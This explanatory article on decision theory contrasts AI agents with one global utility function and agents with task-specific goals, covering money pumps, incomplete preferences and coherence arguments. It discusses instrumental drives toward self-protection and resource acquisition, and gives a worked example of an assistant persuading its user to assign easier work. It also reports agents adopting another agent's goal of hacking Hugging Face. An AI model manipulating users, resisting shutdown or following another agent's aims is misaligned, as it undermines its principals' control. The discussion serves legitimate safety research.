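# Agents with one fixed global objective and agents with task-specific goals

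## The two models of an agent's goals

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices relate to its beliefs and preferences. An agent is anything that picks among options, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. The theory's best-known idealisation is the expected utility maximiser, an agent that assigns a number to every outcome and always takes the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) borrowed this model from economics to reason about very capable machines, and many added the assumption that one unchanging set of numbers determines everything the machine does, in all its tasks and for as long as it runs. This set of numbers is a global objective. In the rival model, an agent's goals apply only within the task at hand. A task-local goal ranks the possible outcomes of one translation or one chess game, but not anything outside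 it.

The two models lead to different expectations about the same machine. If it has a global objective, it may have a reason to arrange future circumstances in its favour while doing its current task, whereas if its goal is specific to that task, it has no such reason, or at least no direct one. An agent of either kind can be a perfect maximiser of expected utility, so asking whether advanced AI would maximise expected utility mostly doesn't help to decide between the models, although disputes over them often turn to that question.

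### Utility and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A utility function assigns higher numbers to more preferred outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If only the order is known, any numbers that preserve it will do, and their averages are meaningless. For example, a coin flip between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, so it ranks above a flip between outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but reverses the ranking of the two flips.

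Lotteries repair this. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a known probability. Offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until the two seem equally good. Suppose that happens at 3/4. Then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up a scale that runs from Amsterdam at 0 to Cardiff at 1, and its utility is 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary: with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4. The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

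EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

So far the averaging is just an assumption about how the traveller judges lotteries. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave four axioms that an agent's preferences must satisfy for this assumption to hold.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
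- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B inside a lottery, and leaving the rest alone, never makes the lottery worse.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

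The theorem connects two descriptions of an agent, but it doesn't show that a rational agent must obey the axioms. The usual argument that it must obey them uses money pumps, which are series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the agent worse off. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) describes an agent that meets the conditions as choosing "as though" it were maximising utility, without necessarily computing or storing any utilities. Whoever applies the theorem chooses the list of outcomes, and the mathematics is the same whether the list contains three cities or a great many possible histories of the universe.

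### What the function covers

Machine translation shows how little the theorem requires. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a translator as a fixed function from strings to strings. If its utility function scores better translations higher, and it always picks the output with the highest expected score, it maximises expected utility over translations and nothing else. More knowledge of the world will improve its work, since a translator that knows some chemistry makes fewer mistakes in chemistry papers, but it will still rank only translations. Drexler also points out that an agent satisfies the axioms trivially if it never acts, if it values all outcomes equally, or if it acts only once, because a single choice has no other choice to contradict.

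A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions an agent passes through, and a context is the task or instruction in force at a given moment. An agent with a global objective has one function U(τ), which assigns a number to every trajectory τ, and it uses that function to judge each act in each task. A task-specific agent has a family of functions u_c(x), one for each context c, each of which ranks only the outcomes x of its own task. Such an agent may satisfy all four axioms within every context, but its functions don't define how to trade off outcomes between contexts, such as how much better a translation must be to make up for a worse chess move.

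Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist who did much to establish the global picture, saw that lack as a problem an agent would have to solve. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the text of a talk on his ideas, gives the example of a chess player that should also play checkers. Before it acts, the system must decide which game to play and how to weigh one against the other, which it does with a utility function. This is a good argument about a system that allocates its own effort, but it is weaker where a user picks the game, because the system then never has to compare a win at chess with a win at checkers.

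Utility is also easy to confuse with reward, the number that a training procedure uses to adjust a machine-learning system. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, lists reward functions among AI's equivalents of utility functions, along with loss functions and value functions. That is a fair description of how engineers specify what they want from a system, but the reward function belongs to the training procedure, whereas a utility function in the theorem's sense describes the preferences of the trained agent. Drexler stresses this difference. In standard reinforcement learning, the algorithm that strengthens rewarded behaviour performs no actions, and the trained agent learns nothing by acting. A chess program that received a point for each win in training can go on playing afterwards without receiving any. Its choices may still fit some utility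 function, perhaps one that tracks winning closely, but we can establish that only by examining those choices. A narrow reward in training therefore does not guarantee a narrow utility function, and a broad reward does not guarantee a broad one.

### Savage's small worlds

People were confining the theory to a limited set of outcomes before there was any debate about AI. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first edition 1954) extended the work of von Neumann and Morgenstern to choices where nobody knows the probabilities. Savage uses "the world" to mean whatever object the person is concerned about, so worlds can differ in size. If the object is the one brown egg in a box of a dozen, the world has two states, good and rotten. If it is the whole dozen, the world has 4,096 states, and each state of the brown egg's world groups together 2,048 of them. A person who uses the smaller world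 ignores whether the other eggs are good or rotten, but can still accept that they exist.

Savage restricted his theory to small worlds because no one could apply it in full. The theory treats a plan for every contingency as a single decision, an idea he attaches to the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its limit, this would mean choosing once, now, among all possible policies for the rest of one's life. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being could come close to doing it; no one can plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way. People therefore isolate manageable problems and apply the theory to those, though Savage admitted that he could give no general rule for isolating them. Binmore argues that the axioms require only that decisions be consistent with one another, and that an agent can check every contingency beforehand only in a small enough world. He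 complains that Savage's modern followers have dropped the restriction and treat the theory as the rational way to decide in all circumstances. According to Binmore, von Neumann and Morgenstern also worked in a small world, that of gambles with objective probabilities, as in a casino.

So expected utility theory works without a list of every possible outcome, but this does not yet yield task-local goals. Savage's own example shows the difference. Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. The value of each car to him depends on what happens later. The convertible's fragility is worth putting up with only if he gets the long holiday somewhere warm that he hopes for, and he would buy neither car if he thought an illness in the family was about to cause a financial emergency. Each outcome in the small world is an uncertain prospect in what Savage calls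 the grand world, and its utility in the small world is its expected utility in the grand one. Although Jones is considering only this purchase, the value he puts on each car still depends on his preferences about his whole life.

A task-local buyer would rank the cars on criteria such as price and comfort, without deriving the ranking from a larger function. In the showroom, the two buyers might be impossible to tell apart. But if the holiday fell through, Jones would change his mind about the convertible and the task-local buyer would not.

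The same distinction bears on Naudé's argument that worries about machines with the wrong goals might be somewhat less urgent because the narrow AI systems of 2023, including chatbots and search engines, all operated in small worlds. That classification no longer fits chatbots well. Levine (2026) observes in *Math for AI Safety* that the first chatbots answered a prompt and stopped, while their successors browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects. Naudé's conclusion also does not quite follow because, as Jones illustrates, the size of the problem an agent is working on does not determine how far its preferences extend.

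### Four ways for an objective to be global

The word "global" combines four properties of an objective that can vary separately: which outcomes it ranks, what period it covers, whether it ever changes, and who supplies it.

A utility function that depends on only one narrow subject can still rank every possible outcome. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligent machine whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which ranks every possible state of the universe by the number of paperclips in it. The same could be true of a translator. If its utility depended only on the quality of one translation, but it could act anywhere in the world, it would rank whole trajectories by how well the translation turned out, and it might have reason to seize extra computing power to polish a sentence. Drexler's translator could not do this, because it can only output text.

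An objective may cover one step, one episode or the entire future. An agent that gives no weight to anything after the current step or episode is myopic. Drexler describes objectives bounded in space, time and scope, which place no value on remote or long-term effects. Such effects may still occur, but the system does not steer towards them. Duration and scope can vary independently. A household robot's objective might cover everything that happens in the home but only until midnight, while a thermostat regulates one temperature for decades.

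Early writers were firmest about whether an agent's objective changes. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as economic utility functions and that almost all of them would protect those functions from modification, but allowed for some exceptional systems that would want to modify theirs. Naudé discusses a less settled possibility, in which an agent fails to reach a goal because its picture of the world was wrong and then changes the goal. A task-specific agent's operative goal, by contrast, changes whenever the context does, and the old goal gives the agent no reason to resist the change.

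The last property is the objective's source. Designers may fix the objective in advance, or a user may supply it for a particular task, as when a passenger tells one of Drexler's hypothetical cars where to go. A user's goal can be ambitious, such as "make me as rich as possible." A goal can also come from another AI agent instead of a person. Levine cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents took up another agent's goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

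### An assistant on Monday and Tuesday

The two models can lead to different decisions, as in this example. An assistant has one task on Monday and another on Tuesday. On Monday it can put all its effort into the task and score 8, or divert some effort to trying to persuade its user to assign an easier task on Tuesday and score 6. It will score 10 on Tuesday if the task is easy and 5 if it is hard. The chance of an easy task on Tuesday is 0.1 if the assistant works only on Monday's task and 0.9 if it also tries to persuade the user. The scores are utilities, so they represent the assistant's preferences.

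| Monday's choice | Monday's score | Expected score on Tuesday | Two-day total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work straight | 8 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 | 13.5 |
| Persuade the user | 6 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 | 15.5 |

An assistant whose utility function is the two-day total persuades, while one whose utility function on Monday is Monday's score works straight. Both maximise expected utility and satisfy the four axioms. They agree on every fact and probability in the table.

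Persuasion lowers Monday's score by 2 points and raises Tuesday's expected score by 4. If the assistant multiplies Tuesday's score by a weight w, persuading is the better choice when 4w > 2, that is, when Tuesday counts for more than half as much as Monday. A fully myopic assistant has w = 0. Each extra 0.1 on the chance of an easy Tuesday adds half a point to Tuesday's expected score, so with equal weights, persuasion must raise that chance by more than 0.4 to make up for the points lost on Monday. An assistant that is poor at persuasion would therefore work without trying to persuade under either objective, and an observer could not tell from this behavior which objective it had.

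The same wording can also describe either kind of goal, depending on the period over which it is applied. Suppose designers give the assistant one permanent rule, to do well at whatever task is in force. If the assistant applies the rule one day at a time, it does Monday's task without trying to influence Tuesday's. If it maximizes its total performance across both days, it has a reason to influence which task comes into force. Having the user supply the goal doesn't remove this incentive either, because a user who asks for the best total over two days gives the assistant a reason to influence the user.

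The Monday-only goal restricts the results the assistant works towards, but not the methods it uses. If persuading the user could raise Monday's score, perhaps by getting them to judge Monday's work more leniently, the assistant would do it.

### From basic drives to AI services

Omohundro's 2008 paper gave the model of an agent with one global objective its modern form. He argued that self-improving machines would be driven to clarify their goals, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. By "drives" he meant tendencies that appear in sufficiently advanced systems unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom had already described, in 2003, a machine that turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He later developed Omohundro's drives into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals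 seek the same means. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) presented this alongside the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. For many readers, the single-minded maximiser became the standard picture of a dangerous AI.

One early objection came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who in 2012 published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, then the main organisation devoted to the dangers of AI. He distinguished an agent, which carries out whatever action scores best on its objective, from a tool, which works out the best action and shows it to a user. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which finds the best route by some measure and leaves the driver free to ignore it. A "tool AI" in this sense may maximise as hard as any agent within its calculation, but a person chooses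 the measure and decides whether to act on the result. The distinction weakens once people let the system carry out its own recommendations.

Drexler's 2019 report went further, proposing that highly capable AI could take the form of many services, each performing tasks with bounded goals. He drew on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can serve nearly any goal. It follows that a highly intelligent system can serve a goal of limited scope and duration, so high intelligence is not evidence of a broad utility function. He also argued that the rational-agent model, an idealisation of human decision-makers, carried tacit biological assumptions, such as that an advanced system would exist continuously and pursue goals out in the world instead of starting up on demand to perform a task. Drexler granted that others had argued persuasively that AI designs tend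 towards mind-like, rational superintelligence, and he disputed only how large a share of the possible designs would end up there. He did not think services were safe by definition, since developers could combine them into a single agent with its own aims, and he considered the unintended emergence of such behaviour a real concern.

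## Whether consistency requires a single utility function

Drexler thought that a highly capable system could keep bounded goals, but a well-known argument implies that it could not do so for long. If an agent's choices do not fit one utility function, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. A capable agent would not keep accepting such losses, so it must come to behave as though it were maximising a single function. Omohundro made this argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of AI, explained it to general readers in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

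The argument concerns dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about and no better in any other. According to Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a reference page on the subject, we might hope to prove that an agent must be following a dominated strategy if its behaviour fits no "consistent global preference ordering". A task-specific agent has no such ordering, so this theorem would count directly against the task-specific model.

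### Cycles, switches and budgets

The simplest money pump exploits circular preferences. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. If it starts with an apple and ten pence, after three rounds it has an apple and one penny. No assignment of numbers to the three foods fits these trades, because the banana would need a higher number than the apple, the carrot a higher number than the banana, and the apple a higher number than the carrot. The agent can lose money even if the trader doesn't charge for every step. In Yudkowsky's version, a diner pays a penny to swap mushroom pizza for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom for free, and ends up with the original slice and a penny less.

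An agent with cyclic preferences might still avoid exploitation, for instance by seeing where the trades lead and refusing the first one. Its preferences would remain as irrational as before. *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* (Levy, 2014) discusses objections of this sort. Levy argues that they also defeat a newer version of the money pump that does not depend on a sequence of trades over time.

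The axiom of independence has its own pump, which Yudkowsky builds from the Allais paradox. Offered $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Offered a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, most prefer to try for the $5 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice implies

u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m)

and the second implies 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m). Doubling both sides of the second inequality gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first.

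Yudkowsky adds a switch and a coin to turn the contradiction into a loss. If the coin lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, the player gets either a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million, depending on the switch, which starts at the certain million. Before the toss, the options amount to a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, and the player pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the coin lands tails, the player now prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved a penny after heads and two pennies after tails.

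Neither pump has much to do with separate tasks, but Yudkowsky's example of a hospital budget comes closer. Robert, an administrator with $100 million, cares only about saving lives. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three; a liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one; training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves an expected hundred. If Robert pays for the transplant and leaves the other two unfunded, he saves one life for $1 million when he could have expected to save 103 for $110,000. If he can't improve on his spending, he will appear to put a consistent price on a life, even if he has no price in mind, apart from complications with projects too large for the remaining budget. For example, if he accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects everything above $600,000, any price in between fits his choices.

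The same reasoning applies when an agent wants several different things. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She finishes with five apples and one orange, having lost three apples regardless of how much she values an orange. She gave four apples for each orange she received but got only two or three for each orange she traded away, and no single exchange rate would justify all three trades.

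The strongest argument for extending one utility function across tasks applies the fruit example to computing time. An assistant that divides its own time between translation and programming could make the same mistake as Alice and produce both worse translations and worse code than it could have. This argument adds the loss from inconsistency to Omohundro's point about chess and checkers and, like that point, doesn't hold where users decide how much time each task gets.

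### What the theorems assume

Yudkowsky acknowledged that his examples were not proofs. He described them as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and for proof he referred readers to other results, chiefly the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the cited results in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and found that none of them supports the claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem connect axioms with expected utility but do not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses from sets of bets, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.

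Wald's theorem comes nearest to showing that consistency requires a single utility function. It establishes that a policy for choosing actions based on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. According to Thornley, Omohundro's 2007 derivation has the same gap because Omohundro overlooks completeness.

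In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson tried to defend each of the four axioms separately. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences escapes those as well. Violating continuity also doesn't guarantee a loss, though it may lead to strange spending. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than accept any risk of C, however small, for a chance of A. Bales shows that such an agent will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 0.01% or less.

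In the discussion of Thornley's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that a theorem based on avoiding money pumps is easy to produce, and gave one. Let A(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from world x to world y, and suppose that no route back to the starting point costs it money overall. If the agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from world 2 to world 3, it must demand payment to move from 3 back to 1, since otherwise the round trip would cost it money. The proof is sound, but Thornley replied that it only rules out cycles, which is far short of showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. The set-up also implicitly assumes completeness, as Shah acknowledged, because A(x, y) is defined for every pair of worlds. The two ended up agreeing about the mathematics but disagreeing about whether earlier writers had made a serious error.

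### Gaps between tasks

Thornley argues that agents do not automatically satisfy completeness, because an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. An agent that has to choose between X and Y will choose something, but sometimes picking X and sometimes Y does not show that it is indifferent. A small improvement to one option reveals the difference. If two pots each contain ten dollars and someone adds a dollar to one of them, anyone who was indifferent will now prefer that pot. But a person might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. That person has a preferential gap, which completeness forbids. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observe that such preferences are everywhere in ordinary life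 and argue for revising decision theory to accommodate them.

An agent with task-local goals has gaps of this kind when we compare outcomes across tasks. Let T be a translation, T+ the same translation with its terminology corrected, and C a piece of code. The agent prefers T+ to T but has a preferential gap between C and either translation, so correcting the terminology does not make it prefer the translation to the code.

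We can represent these preferences with many utility functions, each giving translation a weight w between 0 and 1 and code a weight of 1 − w. T+ scores higher than T at every weight. T scores higher than C at some weights and lower at others, and so does T+. The agent prefers one option to another only if the first scores higher at every weight. Nau proves more generally, in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, that without completeness, a standard set of axioms yields a convex set of expected utilities instead of a single one. The task-specific agent's preferences are therefore orderly and lack only rates of exchange between its tasks.

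### From T+ to C to T

A trader can try to exploit the missing exchange rate. The agent holds T+, and the trader offers C for it. The agent does not prefer T+ to C, so it may accept. The trader then offers T for C, and the agent may accept again. The agent now has T, although it could have kept T+. Since it prefers T+ to T, it might pay a penny to have the terminology corrected, which turns T back into T+. The trader could then repeat the sequence and collect a penny each time. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this form of money pump in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book.

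An agent with cyclic preferences wants each trade it makes, whereas this agent's preferences permit but don't require it to trade T+ for C and then C for T. Thornley therefore proposes that the agent avoid the loss by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up T+, it may keep C but may not trade it for T.

Thornley shows that the rule will not force the agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down option a and later faces b and c, and the rule excludes b because b is worse than a. The rule conflicts with the agent's preferences only if c is worse than b. But then b and c are both worse than a, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned a down. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades it will be offered, and that it can work backwards from later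 choices to earlier ones. Thornley says that if the agent lacks that knowledge or ability, we can blame a loss on its ignorance or poor reasoning rather than on its preferences.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen develops the idea into a formal choice rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent picks any plan that is still acceptable to it, unless another still-acceptable plan was previously better. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. A myopic agent has weaker protection. It cannot be forced into a sure loss as long as it knows what each option yields and its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. But it can still end up with a sure loss by choosing C and then T without considering where it started.

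The drawback of Thornley's rule is that it makes an agent's choices depend on its past. Suppose two agents with the same preferences both hold C, the code, and each is offered T. The first gave up T+ to get the code and must refuse. The second had the code from the beginning and may accept, even though both agents can obtain the same things from now on. To follow the rule, the first agent also needs a record of what it has turned down, and that record gets longer with every choice.

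This is a practical difficulty for an AI system that starts afresh with each task. The system can follow the rule within a session, but if it gives up T+ in one session, it has no memory of this in the next, so it cannot follow the rule across sessions unless someone stores a record for it. How much the loss matters depends on whether any part of the system, or any person using it, was keeping count across both sessions.

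### The case for completing the preferences

Gustafsson holds that rationality requires completeness. To support that view with the pump, he has to explain why an agent may not simply follow Thornley's rule. He could do so with the principle, often called separability, that what an agent may reasonably choose depends only on what it can still reach, not on what it could have had earlier. This principle implies that if one of the two agents holding C may accept T, so may the other. He also needs the premise that preferences are defective if they merely permit a sure loss, because nothing in the pump forces the agent to take one.

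Separability has some appeal because we usually tell people to ignore money they have already spent. An agent that refuses T because it once had T+ looks a little like someone who finishes a bad meal because it was expensive. But Gustafsson is writing about how a rational agent ought to choose, while the argument about AI predicts how machines will choose. Engineers could build a machine that remembers what it has turned down, whether or not philosophers would call it fully rational. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model the behaviour of advanced AI, but he gives no argument for this.

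John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has defended both sides. His "Why Subagents?" (2019) describes an agent that prefers whichever pizza it already has, anchovy or mushroom. It never trades one for the other, so nobody can exploit it, yet no utility function over toppings describes it. Wentworth suggested treating such an agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. In 2023 he and David Lorell withdrew the claim in "Why Not Subagents?", arguing that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies, and that an agent with such preferences will tend to make contracts with itself, or modify itself, until they are complete.

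A veto can prevent a committee from reaching a better option. Suppose the committee holds T and could trade T for C, then C for T+. The member who cares about translation blocks the first trade, so the committee keeps T even though it could have had T+.

A numerical example shows what the members could gain from a contract. The agent expects one of two offers, each with probability 1/2. The translation offer raises its translation score by 3 and lowers its code score by 1. The code offer raises its code score by 3 and lowers its translation score by 1. The agent must decide in advance which offers to accept. The last column gives the weights on translation at which each plan has the highest weighted total.

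| Plan | Expected change in translation score | Expected change in code score | Weight on translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | none |
| Accept only the translation offer | +1.5 | −0.5 | above 3/4 |
| Accept only the code offer | −0.5 | +1.5 | below 1/4 |
| Accept both | +1 | +1 | between 1/4 and 3/4 |

A committee with vetoes refuses both offers and gains nothing. If its members agree beforehand to accept both, each expects to gain a point. The agent then behaves as though it had a single utility function with a weight between 1/4 and 3/4.

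Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way for an agent with incomplete preferences to choose, which he called a myopic veto rule. An agent that looks ahead would go through C to reach T+. In the numerical example, it would also see that accepting both offers beats refusing both, and it could accept both without changing its preferences. It could also accept only the translation offer, since that plan is worse for code but better for translation.

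This reply works against the claim that incomplete preferences must lead to dominated strategies, but it does less to show that the agent's behaviour will look incomplete. In the table, only the dominated plan fits no weight, so an agent that avoids it acts as though it had some exchange rate between translation and code. Wentworth similarly objected to Petersen's post that the agent picks a plan at the outset and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that a single choice does not reveal a preference. An agent that picks B from a set containing A, A+ and B may pick A+ when it faces the same set again. We can therefore predict what the agent will do once it has chosen a plan, but not which plan it will choose next time.

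Petersen also asked how far past choices could narrow the agent's later ones, an effect he calls trammelling. If the agent discovers options it had not foreseen, the rule may require a particular choice between options it cannot compare, as when it must keep C because T is worse than the T+ it gave up. Petersen proves a limit on this for cases without chance events in which comparability is transitive. In these cases, the options can be sorted into groups so that the agent can compare any two within a group but none across groups. However many choices the agent faces, the number of options it is still free to choose between never falls below the number of groups. If translations form one group and code another, at least two options stay open, which could be the best translation and the best code.

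Extending the numerical example to two rounds helps to reconcile the two sides. Suppose the agent accepts only the translation offer in round one and only the code offer in round two. Each plan is undominated on its own. Over both rounds, the agent expects to gain 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 point in each score, whereas accepting every offer would have gained it 2 points in each. An agent that plans the two rounds together can see this and will choose a plan that fits one exchange rate throughout, while an agent that plans them separately has no reason to use the same rate twice. The pressure towards a single utility function therefore applies only across choices that the agent plans together. If it planned its whole existence at once, as in Savage's "Look before you leap", that would include all its choices. If it planned task by task, it would be consistent within each task, but its exchange rates could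 vary between tasks.

### Whether such losses would shape a real system

The argument so far relies on the assumption that a capable agent will get rid of any disposition that puts it at a disadvantage. Bales doubts this. He accepts that developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, that less competent systems will be dropped, and that AI may help improve its successors. He expects this to make the systems less exploitable but not immune to exploitation, because he thinks the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh the benefits.

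Company boards illustrate why. Suppose one director ranks three proposals Z, X, Y, another ranks them X, Y, Z, and a third ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The board has the same cyclic preferences as the agent with the fruit, even though each director's ranking is consistent. Companies face intense competition and still let their boards decide by majority vote, so either the cycles do little harm in practice or majority voting has advantages that outweigh the harm. Bales makes the same observation about democracies, whose preferences can change with each government. He offers these cases only as suggestive, and they are only that, because a board votes on a few proposals a month while an AI system might deal with automated traders thousands of times a day.

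The benefits of immunity to money pumps depend on whether someone would actually exploit the agent. An exploiter would have to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to offer. Anyone in that position could usually gain as much in other ways. Fraudsters use false information, and investors profit by knowing more than the people they trade with. Neither method requires the other party to violate an axiom. Losses can also arise without an exploiter if an agent happens to face the wrong sequence of choices, but Bales thinks this justifies only a limited degree of immunity. He allows that AI systems may differ from people here, because an adversary might obtain a system's code and search it for weaknesses.

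Making preferences satisfy the axioms takes time, however, that could instead go to improving, say, the system's understanding of the stock market, which might protect it better. Another drawback arises only when one AI system trains another. Suppose the first system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To give its successor consistent preferences, it must drop one of these. If it drops the preference for C over A, the successor may spend resources to get A instead of C. For the first system, that is worse than wasting the resources, because it prefers C.

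The most serious difficulty is computational. If an agent describes the possible states of the world in enough detail, finding the option with the highest expected utility becomes intractable, meaning that the computation grows too fast for any feasible computer to complete. This remains true even if the agent only needs to behave as though it had done the calculation. Iris van Rooij and her colleagues, whose work Bales draws on, argue that an agent that always chose as if it were maximising expected utility would have to have solved the intractable problem somehow, since its dispositions would amount to a solution.

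Bales does not take this as decisive. An agent can use a coarser description of the world, settle for an approximation, or behave like a maximiser only in the situations it is most likely to meet. Each option makes the problem easier but gives up some of the consistency claimed in the original argument. Savage recommended coarse descriptions and a limited range of situations for people too, so computational limits seem to favour consistency within small worlds over consistency across all of them.

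This leaves the weaker prediction that advanced systems will come closer to maximising expected utility than they would have without this pressure, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. Which of the two models better describes a system's goals then depends largely on the kind of work developers train it to do. Training on separate tasks penalises inconsistency within each task but has little effect on how the system trades one task off against another. Training on long projects, in which the system divides a fixed budget among many jobs, would penalise the kind of mistake Alice made with her fruit.

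### Any behaviour fits some utility function

The argument would have another weakness even if the pressure towards consistency were overwhelming. No utility function over apples, bananas and carrots fits the behaviour of the agent that pays three pence to get its apple back, but Bales points out that one over outcomes at particular times does. The agent may value a banana at time 1 above an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 above a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 above a carrot at time 3. In that case, it paid for three things it wanted and made no mistake. We can find a utility function to fit any behaviour this way, because we can always write one that assigns a high number to what the agent did and zero to everything else. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about an agent's entire history.

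It follows that a task-specific agent also has a single utility function, in this thin sense. Let U(τ) be the number of times in trajectory τ that the agent acts as it actually does when pursuing its current task. The agent maximises U, but this doesn't help us predict what it will do in a new situation, and it gives the agent no reason to interfere today with tomorrow's task. To make predictions, we have to restrict the utility functions we consider, for example to those that depend only on how much fruit and money the agent ends up with. The money pump then shows a real loss, but that result depends largely on the restriction.

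AI Impacts adds that coherence arguments apply only to something with preferences that its own choices could thwart. A task-specific agent's goal can therefore change between tasks without thwarting any preference the agent has. Suppose a user asks an assistant on Monday to convert a database to a new format, and on Tuesday a different user asks it to convert the database back. The assistant has used computing time twice and left the database as it was, which is the pattern of a money pump. If the assistant had a preference about the whole two days, such as to save computing time or to leave the database in the better format, it would have reason to object on Tuesday or to talk Monday's user out of the request. If its goals cover one request at a time, it has done both jobs properly, and the waste is a problem for the people who own the database.

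The axioms are compatible with both assistants, as in the earlier example of the assistant that could try to persuade its user, so we cannot use them to predict which kind an advanced system would be. Shah drew a similar conclusion in his exchange with Thornley. He said that a case for danger from AI cannot rest on coherence theorems alone, and also needs an argument that the AI will be goal-directed. He thought there were plausible arguments for this that did not come from the theorems. Bales suggests studying the techniques people use to build AI systems, or asking whether capable agents tend to have simple utility functions. One simple function assigns one point to every game of chess won, no matter when or where it is played, with no limit on the number of games. An agent with that function would have a use for almost any resource it could get.

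## What a global objective predicts about behaviour

Any behaviour fits some utility function, even that of the agent that paid three pence to get its apple back. Rohin Shah made this point in 2018 with a function that assigns 1 to the trajectory the agent follows and 0 to all others.

If every possible machine maximises some utility function, we can't predict what a machine will do just from knowing that it is a maximiser. To predict that it will seek power, for example, we need some further assumption about its goals. Shah made this point against a common argument for expecting danger from AI. The argument holds that a superintelligent machine will make no mistakes we could exploit, so it must look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and that such maximisers are dangerous.

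### Twitching robots and round trips

Shah describes a robot that only twitches. It perfectly maximises the function that scores its actual history at 1, yet it doesn't protect itself, gather resources or try to ensure that it twitches tomorrow. A robot that wanted to twitch as often as possible would do all of those things. The two robots could move identically today and still respond very differently to someone trying to unplug them. Shah also describes an agent that always takes the option labelled A, and Drexler describes one that never acts. Both satisfy the axioms trivially. AI Impacts concludes that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour, under any definition of "goal-directed" that excludes some behaviour.

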